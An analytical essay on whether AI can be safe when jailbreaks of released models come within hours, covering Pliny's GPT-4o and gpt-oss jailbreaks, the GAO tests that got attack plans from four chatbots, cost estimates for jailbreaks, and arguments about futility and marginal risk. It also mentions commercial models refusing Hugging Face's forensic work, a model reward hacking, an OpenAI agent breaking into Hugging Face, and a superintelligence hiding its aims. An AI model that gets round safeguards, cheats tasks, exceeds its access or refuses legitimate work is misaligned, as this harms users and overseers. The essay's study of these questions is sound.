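# Can AI be made safe if every released model is soon jailbroken?

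## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers release them with safeguards (or guardrails) meant to stop them from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give such help anyway. Jailbreak specialists usually succeed within hours or days of a release. Some observers conclude that AI cannot be made safe, and others that safe AI was the wrong goal. Many add that the internet was never safe either.

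OpenAI's GPT-4o is an early, well-documented case of a model jailbroken soon after release. OpenAI launched it at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, VentureBeat (2024) reported, someone using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak on the social network X that anyone could copy into ChatGPT. Its results, explicit song lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray image, were modest. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI later patched the workaround. In an interview for the same article, Pliny claimed that nobody had ever fully patched any of these jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would get one working again if it seemed to have stopped. VentureBeat printed this claim without confirmation from OpenAI.

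In a related episode some weeks after the launch, Pliny used ChatGPT's own tools to publish a ready-made jailbroken version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it after a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*. OpenAI confirmed in a statement carried by BGR that it had acted over a breach of its policies.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Gülen (2025) reports in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* that the jailbreaker Pliny announced a jailbreak within hours. Pliny's evidence was a set of screenshots that appeared to show instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Gülen mentions no outside check of their accuracy. He adds that for about a year and a half Pliny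 had broken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days, but he cites no confirmation from OpenAI. This record is roughly what people mean when they say that every model is jailbroken immediately.

The evidence on Grok 4.5 is better, because it comes from outside testers who ran the same attacks on several models. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). Three weeks later FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers had run several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker with their toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. For Grok 4.5, they estimated $58 for a jailbreak that drew out harmful information in every field they tested, and $24 for one in the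 cyber field alone. They gave no times for the attacks, so the result shows that Grok 4.5 was cheap to break but not whether anyone broke it on its first day.

### Safeguards, and ways past them

"Harmful help" includes advice on building weapons, on cyberattacks and on self-harm, as well as deepfakes, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

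Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. The request may first go through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller automated system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs such classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity uses. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because of refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. Another classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also suspend the user's account, delete the exchange, or limit from the start what the public version of the model can do. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic set such limits in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model.

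Developers do not apply every safeguard to every model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure among the large developers in this industry body. They set capability thresholds in advance, test each new model against them, and add safeguards once a model could otherwise enable serious harm.

GAO investigators encountered several of these measures in spring 2026, when they covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as people planning an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four services reacted at some point with refusals, removal of information or account suspension. The investigators got past these measures with common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each service in under 12 hours. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according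 to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), and two others removed parts of chat histories, though the investigators could not tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

Most of these safeguards don't apply to an open-weight model. When someone runs gpt-oss on their own computer, OpenAI has no account to suspend and can't screen their use with its classifiers. The model still has its refusal training, but the user can remove that by retraining the parameters.

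Jailbreaks vary as much as safeguards do. A screenshot of a chatbot producing something toxic may show a lucky accident that nobody could repeat on a different request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compared it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. He stressed that seriously harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so a trick that works once is of little use for them. FAR.AI's researchers count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

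Davies also explained why posts on X can make jailbreaking look easier than it is on the most dangerous subjects. Developers concentrate their effort on a few of these subjects, so his team took about five hours to break a model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful requests. An embarrassing answer on launch day may come from a subject the developer defended only lightly.

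### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone bypasses the safeguards of every released model, usually soon after release.
2. A safe model is one that nobody can get to help with harm.
3. So no released model is safe.
4. This will not change.
5. So safe AI is unattainable, or it was a misconceived goal from the start.

Step 1 is a factual claim, so it needs a record of which models were attacked, who tried, how long they took, what they got, and whether anyone else confirmed it. Posts on X are a poor record because people announce the jailbreaks that worked and seldom the attempts that failed. Reports from testers who cover every model they tried are better evidence. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tested. FAR.AI's result is more mixed. Its researchers found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6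 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000. However, they had deliberately held back some attacks, and they declined to call either model secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that did get cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Step 1 is therefore fairly well supported, provided that "soon" can mean later than the first day and that the people trying are skilled.

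A model with a low failure rate can still be jailbroken soon after release, because an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the November 2026 figures for chemical-weapons requests are 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance passes one half after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent (a technique that has failed once will often fail again), and one success is still not a universal jailbreak.

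Step 2 is a definition, so no experiment can establish it. Its defenders have to argue that this is the kind of safety worth caring about. It requires zero failures, so a model that refused every request would count as safe. That is why *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers want a model that is both useful and hard to misuse, and any serious version of step 2 has to require both.

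Step 3 follows logically from the first two steps, provided that the bypass in step 1 yields the harm in step 2. The GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024 would hardly meet that condition, going by VentureBeat's report, because explicit lyrics are not what most people fear from AI. The GAO plans come much closer. Speed doesn't affect the inference, because under the definition in step 2 a model broken after a year is as unsafe as one broken after four hours. The difference does matter a great deal to anyone who hopes that safeguards will delay harm.

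Step 4 is a prediction. A few years of failures give it only limited support, because attackers and defenders are both changing their methods. Stronger support would require either a proof that no safeguard can ever hold or a trend showing that defenders are not gaining. Specialists assess defenders' progress differently. Davies granted that some safeguards had improved a great deal but still thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. FAR.AI's researchers wrote that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because FAR.AI was talking about weaknesses with known remedies and Davies about attackers who keep inventing new methods.

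Step 5 is a practical judgement, and each half needs an extra premise. Calling safe AI unattainable assumes that nothing short of the standard in step 2 counts as safe. Calling it misconceived requires a claim about values, for instance that adults should be free to get whatever a model can produce. Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and that it would be better to remove them. He was combining the prediction with the claim about values, but a person can accept either without the other.

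### Three meanings of "safe"

Much of the argument's force comes from a word that changes its meaning between step 2 and step 5.

In step 2, a "safe" model is an unbreakable one, meaning that nobody can bypass its safeguards. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and none met this standard. They all scored worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use.

"Safe" can also mean that a model adds little harm even when someone bypasses its safeguards. This added harm, beyond what people could already do with other available tools, is called marginal risk. OpenAI used this standard to defend releasing gpt-oss. According to Gülen, the company put the larger model through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, meaning further training to make it as dangerous as possible, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the models stayed below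 the company's high-risk thresholds. If that is right, Pliny's jailbreak showed that the models were breakable, which OpenAI had in effect allowed for, but did not weaken the case for releasing them.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum that uses the same idea to rate jailbreaks. Raters give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four counts: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how widely it works, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Added capability counts most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help knock a website offline would score zero on added capability if black-market services already do the job equally well. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on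 it yet.

The GAO test shows how much the two meanings can differ. The investigators showed that all four services could be broken, but they settled little about marginal risk. They said that the information they obtained was not new, though the services had assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic asked whether this was any better than an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its remit. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

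"Safe" can also mean that the model does not itself pursue harm. A jailbreak is misuse, because a person wants something harmful and the model helps. Misalignment is harm that comes from what the model itself pursues, without any user asking for it. Gray Swan measures the two separately, with jailbreak tests and a test for reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheats to complete ordinary work. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs without any attacker involved. How well a model refuses harmful requests does not determine whether it cheats, but people use "safe" for both. Artificial Analysis, for example, motivates its safety index partly with incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their assigned goals, but as a first step it measures refusals.

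The release-day record is evidence that models are breakable. The alarming reading of step 5 also requires showing that breakable models do much harm or will turn out to have harmful aims.

People respond to this gap in three ways. Some hold that safeguards always fail and that everyone should plan accordingly, though they disagree sharply about whether that means far stricter limits on AI or none. Others agree that every model can be broken but think this matters little, because people have lived for decades with an internet that was never safe. Defenders of safeguards argue that a measure can work even if it can be broken. They rely on defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect safeguards so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. They expect this to make misuse harder and to gain time.

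These camps disagree on four questions. Is a jailbreak-proof model impossible in principle? If it is not, or if nobody can prove it either way, is jailbreaking at least getting harder? When a jailbreak succeeds, does it cause harm that would not have happened otherwise? And is the ease of jailbreaking a model evidence about whether its own aims can be made safe?

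## The case that safeguards always fail, and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

In June 2026 the US government classified Claude Fable 5 as a dangerous weapon, and Anthropic shut off access to it days after its release, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). Officials then said Fable could return if Anthropic made it impossible to jailbreak, according to *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* by Ben Goertzel, who builds systems that combine neural networks with formal logic. Goertzel thought no developer could meet this condition, and so did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*. But Goertzel recommended more open models, while Marcus wanted to curtail language models until someone finds a better technology.

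Pliny, the jailbreaker behind the GPT-4o and gpt-oss episodes, is closer to Goertzel's position. TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, a written summary of a December 2025 interview, reports Pliny's claim that no company has yet built a model Pliny couldn't crack. On this view, malicious users will always find a workaround or move to open models, while honest users get weaker systems because each added layer of safety removes some capability. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast with Pliny and a fellow jailbreaker, John V, sums up their opinion of guardrails as "security theater". Pliny would prefer jailbreakers to publish their techniques and the hidden instructions companies give their models, so that people know what the systems can do. Pliny thinks the real safety work is in the physical world, presumably including measures such as controlling dangerous materials.

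The claim of a perfect record comes from Pliny, and Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge, which offered a $30,000 bounty, did not test it. Pliny declined to take part, complaining of interface bugs, faulty judging and shifting rules, and demanding that Anthropic open-source the data.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, went further in a June 2026 post, calling the field of AI safety a failure. But the field also studies what models pursue when no attacker is present and how to limit damage after a safeguard breaks, and a bypassed refusal is weak evidence about either kind of work.

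### One gap is enough

A defender has to handle every request that anyone might send, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of only 100 tokens.

In Lenny's Podcast's *Why securing AI is harder than anyone expected and guardrails are failing* (2025), Sander Schulhoff, who organises competitions in attacking language models, says that a programmer who fixes a bug in ordinary software can be almost certain it is gone. He thinks fixing a language model gives no such certainty. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) adds that all the leading companies build guardrails with the same basic techniques. If so, a weakness in one model may well exist in the others, which would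 fit Pliny's experience that old jailbreaking techniques, slightly changed, often work on new models.

The attacker can also keep trying, so even a safeguard with a small failure rate will probably be broken eventually, as the Gray Swan figures showed. Goertzel concludes that any serious security claim has to cover whole attack campaigns rather than single prompts.

This is right as far as it goes, but it assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and that after each failure there is a chance *d* that the provider suspends the account. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

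*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at one in a thousand and *d* at one in a hundred, that comes to about 9%, so the attacker would need about eleven accounts on average. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the asymmetry depends on whether the defender can watch and respond. A suspension that comes too late, like the one in the GAO test, doesn't help, and someone running an open-weight model at home has no account to suspend.

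Defenders can also inspect a model's outputs, so they don't have to anticipate every input. Goertzel proposes quarantining any suspicious answer while several separate checks work out what it would enable someone to do. Any one check could block the answer, and failing to find a problem would not count as approval. An attacker would then have to get past all the checks at once. Goertzel reports no test results for this design, and he warns that checks built inside one company tend to share blind spots and fail together. Still, the claim that "one gap is enough" applies better to a single defense than to several different ones.

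### Attackers can choose another model

Someone who fails to jailbreak a well-defended model can try a less well-defended one. The gap between FAR.AI's cost estimates for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggests how much an attacker might save. In a May 2026 post, Ramez Naam, a clean-energy investor and author, argued that safety must exist at the level of the whole ecosystem and "not (just)" the individual model, since open-weight models are already out and people can jailbreak them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2026) endorsed the post in *Co-sign*. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind Fable and that open-source models are less than a year behind.

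This seems to be the best of the futility arguments, because it would hold even if one company built a perfect safeguard. But switching models only helps an attacker if the other model can do the job, and Schneier's estimate implies that for a while it can't do the hardest tasks. A year's delay isn't a permanent barrier, but it gives defenders a good deal of time to patch software.

One case complicates the claim that attackers will go elsewhere. Latent Space mentions that Anthropic had disclosed real-world attacks carried out with a jailbroken Claude, and that Pliny had predicted such attacks 11 months earlier. Pliny can fairly cite this as a failure of safeguards. However, the attackers chose to jailbreak a closed model when open ones were available, so they presumably thought it was worth the trouble.

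Goertzel accepts that determined attackers will get the capability somewhere, but still defends safeguards on public services because most people use whatever is cheap and easy to reach. If legitimate users pass the checks on the main services while attackers have to set up their own copies, most of the use will be legitimate. In cybersecurity this should favour defenders, who can use the same skill as attackers to look for holes in their own systems. A company can also usually recover from a breach and patch the hole.

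Goertzel doesn't extend this to engineered pathogens. Nobody can patch a released pathogen, one successful attack may be enough, and making a pathogen takes different skills from defending against it. He admits that neither open nor closed models make this case easy. The substitution argument is also weakest here as a reason to think safeguards are pointless, because keeping out even some of the less determined attackers could prevent an irreversible harm. The argument is stronger once an equally capable open-weight model exists, unless developers find safeguards that survive retraining.

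### The burden on legitimate users

In July 2026 an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's forensic team tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of about 17,000 attacker actions. Forkast reports that the models' safeguards repeatedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, presents this as a reversal of some developers' claim that closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous.

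In the Fable dispute, the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that the supposed jailbreak consisted of ordinary defensive requests to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She wrote that developers couldn't remove that ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". If she is right, officials mistook a legitimate use of the model for a broken safeguard.

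Safeguards burden mostly honest people because malicious requests are rare. If 100 of a million security requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 90 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The attackers may then try again with more skill and patience than the people doing their jobs. So critics can consistently complain both that safeguards block too much and that they don't stop determined attackers.

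Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what the 90 requests would have led to. It would be absurd for help with a routine bug, but might be well worth making for help with a nerve agent, which far fewer people have a legitimate need to request. The Hugging Face case comes from the field where attack and defence overlap most, so refusals may do less harm in other fields.

Goertzel suggests ways to reduce the downside. A service could give a user the security fix and a test for it but withhold the sequence of exploits, and it could ask for proof that the user controls the code. Withholding the exploits offers limited protection, however, because, as Moussouris points out, a good fix often reveals the hole it closes. Marcus doubts that any guardrail can avoid being either too restrictive or too permissive, and says that none has so far.

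Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, describes the trade-off a little differently, writing that an AI system today can be any two of fast, smart and secure. Taken literally, this doesn't imply that safeguards always fail, because a developer could make a system secure by giving up speed. Schneier objects that companies make these choices secretly, while racing one another. He wants public funding for open models and for open-source "harnesses", the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks. Pliny's complaint about lost capability supports this remedy at least as well as it supports removing safeguards.

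### Safeguards that reassure too much

A visible refusal may persuade people that a system is safer than it is. Pliny advises users and businesses, in TWiT's summary, not to assume that an AI's protections will hold. In the interview with Schulhoff, the host relays a remark by the technologist Alex Komoroske that there has been no massive attack so far because few organisations have adopted these systems deeply, not because the systems are secure. On that view, a company could easily mistake a year without such an attack for evidence of security, when it is a poor guide to the next year.

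The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that focusing on well-behaved models can make the whole system more dangerous. Airlines and banks design procedures that still work when a pilot makes a mistake or an employee is dishonest. For AI, the equivalent would be limits on the computing power, networks and equipment that a model can access.

The concern about false assurance is sensible, but it is a reason to report how often safeguards fail and to back them up with other controls. It justifies removing safeguards only if people can't be told the truth about them.

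Pliny's own remedy is to publish working jailbreaks. This certainly corrects false confidence, but it also gives everybody the technique, and many of Pliny's published techniques keep working for months, according to TWiT's summary. Testers can correct false confidence with less risk by reporting what a jailbreak cost and what it produced, as FAR.AI did.

### From the same record to a halt

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts most of what Pliny says about safeguards and concludes that nobody should build more powerful general AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he suggested that people had got every language model to do something its developers didn't intend. If developers can't control the systems they have, he reasoned, they have no basis for expecting to control far more capable ones. He would have developers build only narrow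 tools for particular problems.

Fridman objected that an unintended answer is far from a catastrophe. Yampolskiy replied that the failures of present systems cause limited damage because the systems aren't capable of more. He argued that if a system could affect all of humanity, its failures could too.

He contrasted this with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a break-in can get a new password and credit card. With a threat to human existence, he argued, there is only one chance. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a serious error on the first try, and then keep it free of errors indefinitely.

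This contrast explains much of why Yampolskiy disagrees with people who dismiss jailbreaks. They expect to recover from failures, and he doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar distinction. If criminals use open-weight models for hacking, there will be damage and lawsuits, and society can then ban the models if it needs to. But a hostile superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so waiting for evidence would be foolish.

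If that distinction is right, the jailbreak record supports Yampolskiy less than he suggests. Jailbreaks are failures that developers saw and survived. He needs a separate argument to get from those to a failure with no second chance, either that a powerful system would pursue harmful aims or that people could use it to do something irreversible. Goertzel's remarks on pathogens show that the second possibility doesn't require a superintelligence. But neither possibility follows from the fact that every model has been broken. The premise that every future model will be breakable also needs either a proof or more than a few years of examples.

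### A climb to Armageddon

Yampolskiy's reply to Fridman includes the idea that failures get worse as systems get more powerful. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, turned this idea into a formal argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. You shouldn't give it to her, because she will break a few bones if she falls without it but may die if she falls from higher up.

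They then give AI the climber's part. In slightly simplified form, the premises are these:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

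These premises imply that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Suppose that AI's capacity for harm doubles every year, and that safety measures delay the first failure from the second year to the fourth. The failure will then do four times as much damage. Because the premises are about expectations, the conclusion follows even if some late failures are no worse than some early ones.

Cappelen and colleagues call the conclusion highly implausible and invite readers to find the false premise, though they think this is hard. They don't apply the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

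Their "optimists" deny premise 1. For them to be right, safety has to improve faster than danger grows, because just making failures rarer only postpones the next one. This is possible in principle. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, a failure will come eventually, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 81%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk can keep falling like this. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, so the risk can't fall below some minimum, and with any fixed minimum, failure eventually becomes certain again. They also think that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board, while doing damage takes no precision. And even if AI strengthens attack and defence equally, a brief advantage for attack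 could be enough to cause disaster. These are reasons for worry, but they don't establish how high the minimum risk is or how soon failure would come. If the minimum is low enough, that could take a very long time.

"Mitigators" accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, that some damage is irreversible, and that mitigation may delay failures until a more dangerous time. But they don't object to developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They also compare some mitigation to handles fixed to a cliff, which could be a great idea because a climber can grab them as she falls, even though they also help her climb higher.

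"Holists" consider what happens after the first failure. Some hope that a serious failure will teach people how to avoid the next one, while others hope that AI's benefits will outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues think the lessons are likely to come too slowly and the benefits are too speculative to justify the risk.

Another holist reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be larger, because it will hit the town, but you should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues present holism as a challenge to premise 3. The example seems to me to count against premise 2 instead, because the first disaster is worse but the world is better. They respond that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that safety measures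 might make them happen sooner by attracting money to AI. But they grant that the case is complicated.

### Whether jailbreaks fit the argument

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The jailbreaks described so far produced song lyrics, apparent recipes and attack plans that nobody carried out, so they aren't failures by this definition. They show that safeguards break, but a broken safeguard is at most one step towards such an event. The record of jailbreaks therefore can't establish premise 1.

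They say that other definitions would work too, though the choice is delicate. If any jailbreak counts as a failure, premise 1 is true but premise 3 is doubtful. The first failure happened years ago, to much weaker models, and no safeguard added now can postpone it. Even if the count restarts with each new model, a safeguard that is broken within hours postpones failure by only those hours. It is therefore difficult to argue both that safeguards are futile because they always fail at once and that they are harmful because they delay failure until it is catastrophic.

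A jailbreak also differs from a climber's fall because developers usually carry on afterwards. OpenAI patched the GPT-4o workaround and went on releasing models. Fable is a partial exception, since a reported jailbreak helped take that leading model off the market, but the interruption was brief. By early August Willison was writing about a game he had made with Fable 5. So frequent small failures haven't yet kept AI at a safe level of capability, as an early fall keeps a climber at a safe height. They have given developers many chances to learn without the serious accident that the learning holists thought necessary.

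Safeguards may still encourage developers to release more dangerous models. Large developers add safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold, and then they release it. Without safeguards to justify a release, some might hold the model back, though the release of Grok 4.5 with such weak safeguards suggests that others might not. A jailbroken model might also one day help somebody kill 10,000 people. If safeguards only delay that attack, the attacker could have a stronger model by then, but the rest of society could also have better vaccines and patched software. Whether the delay helps or hurts depends on what people do with it, which Cappelen and colleagues' premises leave open.

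## The comparison with the internet, which was never safe either

Anyone who hopes that society will use a delay well can point to the internet, which nobody ever made secure and which most people use every day. People who compare AI with the internet make two claims. The availability claim is that whatever a jailbroken model might reveal is already online, so jailbreaks do no extra harm. The tolerance claim accepts that jailbreaks do some extra harm, but holds that society could cope with it, as it copes with an insecure internet. The two claims need different evidence, and a person can hold either one without the other.

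### The availability claim

In their newsletter post *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that information on creating pathogens is easy to find on the internet. They say the hard parts come later, when a would-be bioterrorist has to obtain raw materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the result. In a longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

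This argument about marginal risk works only if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere with the same effort. But help can include more than facts. Someone with a search engine still has to tell good instructions from bad ones and work out why a step failed, and a model may be able to do both. In the GAO test, the chatbots saved time without revealing anything new. And when an AI agent breaks into a company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the information available online hardly matters, because the agent does the work itself.

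Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help with the later steps, since it has some use in almost all knowledge work. They also criticise an OpenAI study that compared people using a model with people using the internet, because it measured only how well participants found information. They want to know whether AI can help somebody get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. So their claim, that bioterrorists are not held back by a lack of facts, is narrower than the slogan. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model adds over a web search, and the answer could change with each new model.

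Their remark that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk is less conclusive than it seems, because AI can make an attack easier even if the internet already does. The stronger part of their argument is practical. Restricting access to dangerous materials works against an attacker whether he learned his methods from a website, a chatbot or a library.

Legislators have faced the availability problem before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions, and left most of the information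 alone. That may have been the right choice, but it doesn't show that the information was harmless.

### The tolerance claim

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, put the tolerance claim most bluntly in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*. In the long extracts in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019), he argues that nobody knows how to build a complex system that is secure. For decades, security specialists had warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" unless engineers rebuilt everything from the ground up. Organisations kept applying minor patches instead, and the catastrophe didn't come. Odlyzko asks whether any cyber disaster has hurt a large population nearly as much as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

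Odlyzko also points out that simple tools for strengthening security went unused for decades and nothing terrible happened. This counts against the view that only constant vigilance has kept the internet going. The CircleID column *Putting Cyber Threats Into Perspective* (2019) cites Odlyzko with approval and argues that cybersecurity's political importance has grown far out of proportion to the actual threat.

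Neither piece is about jailbreaks. Drawing a conclusion about AI from them requires assuming that breakable models resemble the internet in whatever ways made its insecurity tolerable. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, which nobody can judge without knowing how the internet's insecurity became tolerable.

### Detection, payment and repair

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, asked why almost every computer system in service was still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research. His answer was mainly economic. Security is expensive and a nuisance, and people had suffered too little damage to want more of it.

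He thought people treat their houses much the same way. A lock keeps out casual intruders, but it won't stop a determined burglar. Burglary stays down mostly because the police catch enough burglars to make it an unattractive career. A burglar weighs what he would gain against the punishment multiplied by his chance of receiving it. The owner weighs the cost of better protection against the cost of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one card purchase in a thousand is fraudulent and the average purchase is $100. Fraud then costs ten cents per purchase, and an extra check that costs twenty cents in delays and lost sales isn't worth having, even if it stops every fraud.

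Card companies constantly make decisions of this kind. They can look for odd patterns across millions of transactions, which no cardholder could do. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, and the bank or the merchant usually covers the rest of the loss. A refund undoes most of the harm to the customer.

Spam filtering also relies on an email provider that handles enough messages to recognise a bulk campaign. The provider pays for the filter because customers would leave a service full of junk. When the filter flags a legitimate message by mistake, the recipient can usually find it in the spam folder.

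Patching divides the work of securing software among many people. Outside researchers and automated tools find many of the flaws, some companies pay bounties for reports, and the maker writes a fix, which each user still has to install. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with it. Backups can restore damaged files, but as Lampson notes, they don't help with secrecy. Restoring stolen medical records from a backup doesn't make them private again.

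Security works best when whoever could prevent a loss also has to pay for it. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson gave the classic example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). If an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless. The American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson also observed that computer owners might spend $100 to protect their own machines but not even $1 to stop them from being used to attack other people's.

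Anderson's examples weaken Lampson's argument that people's reluctance to pay for security is a strong sign that bad security isn't costing them much. That inference is reasonable if the people who decline to pay are the ones who suffer, but if somebody else suffers, we would expect low spending even when the harm is large.

AI developers look rather like the careless banks in this respect. When a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner and perhaps her bank lose the money, while the developer may lose only some reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost of such harms, but they see no legal way to make them do so.

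### What the insecurity costs

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The US economy produced roughly $30 trillion that year, so the reported losses equaled about 0.07% of output, or about $60 per resident.

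The true figure must be higher, because many victims never complain to the FBI and others report only part of what they lost. The reported total for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, was only $32.3 million, but Security Point Break (2026) cites the FBI's warning that victims often leave out downtime, lost business and repairs. Lampson, however, complained that security experts and antivirus vendors have a strong incentive to exaggerate the cost of incidents that become public. If real losses were ten times the reported ones, they would come to about 0.7% of output, which is a lot of money but a loss an economy can function with.

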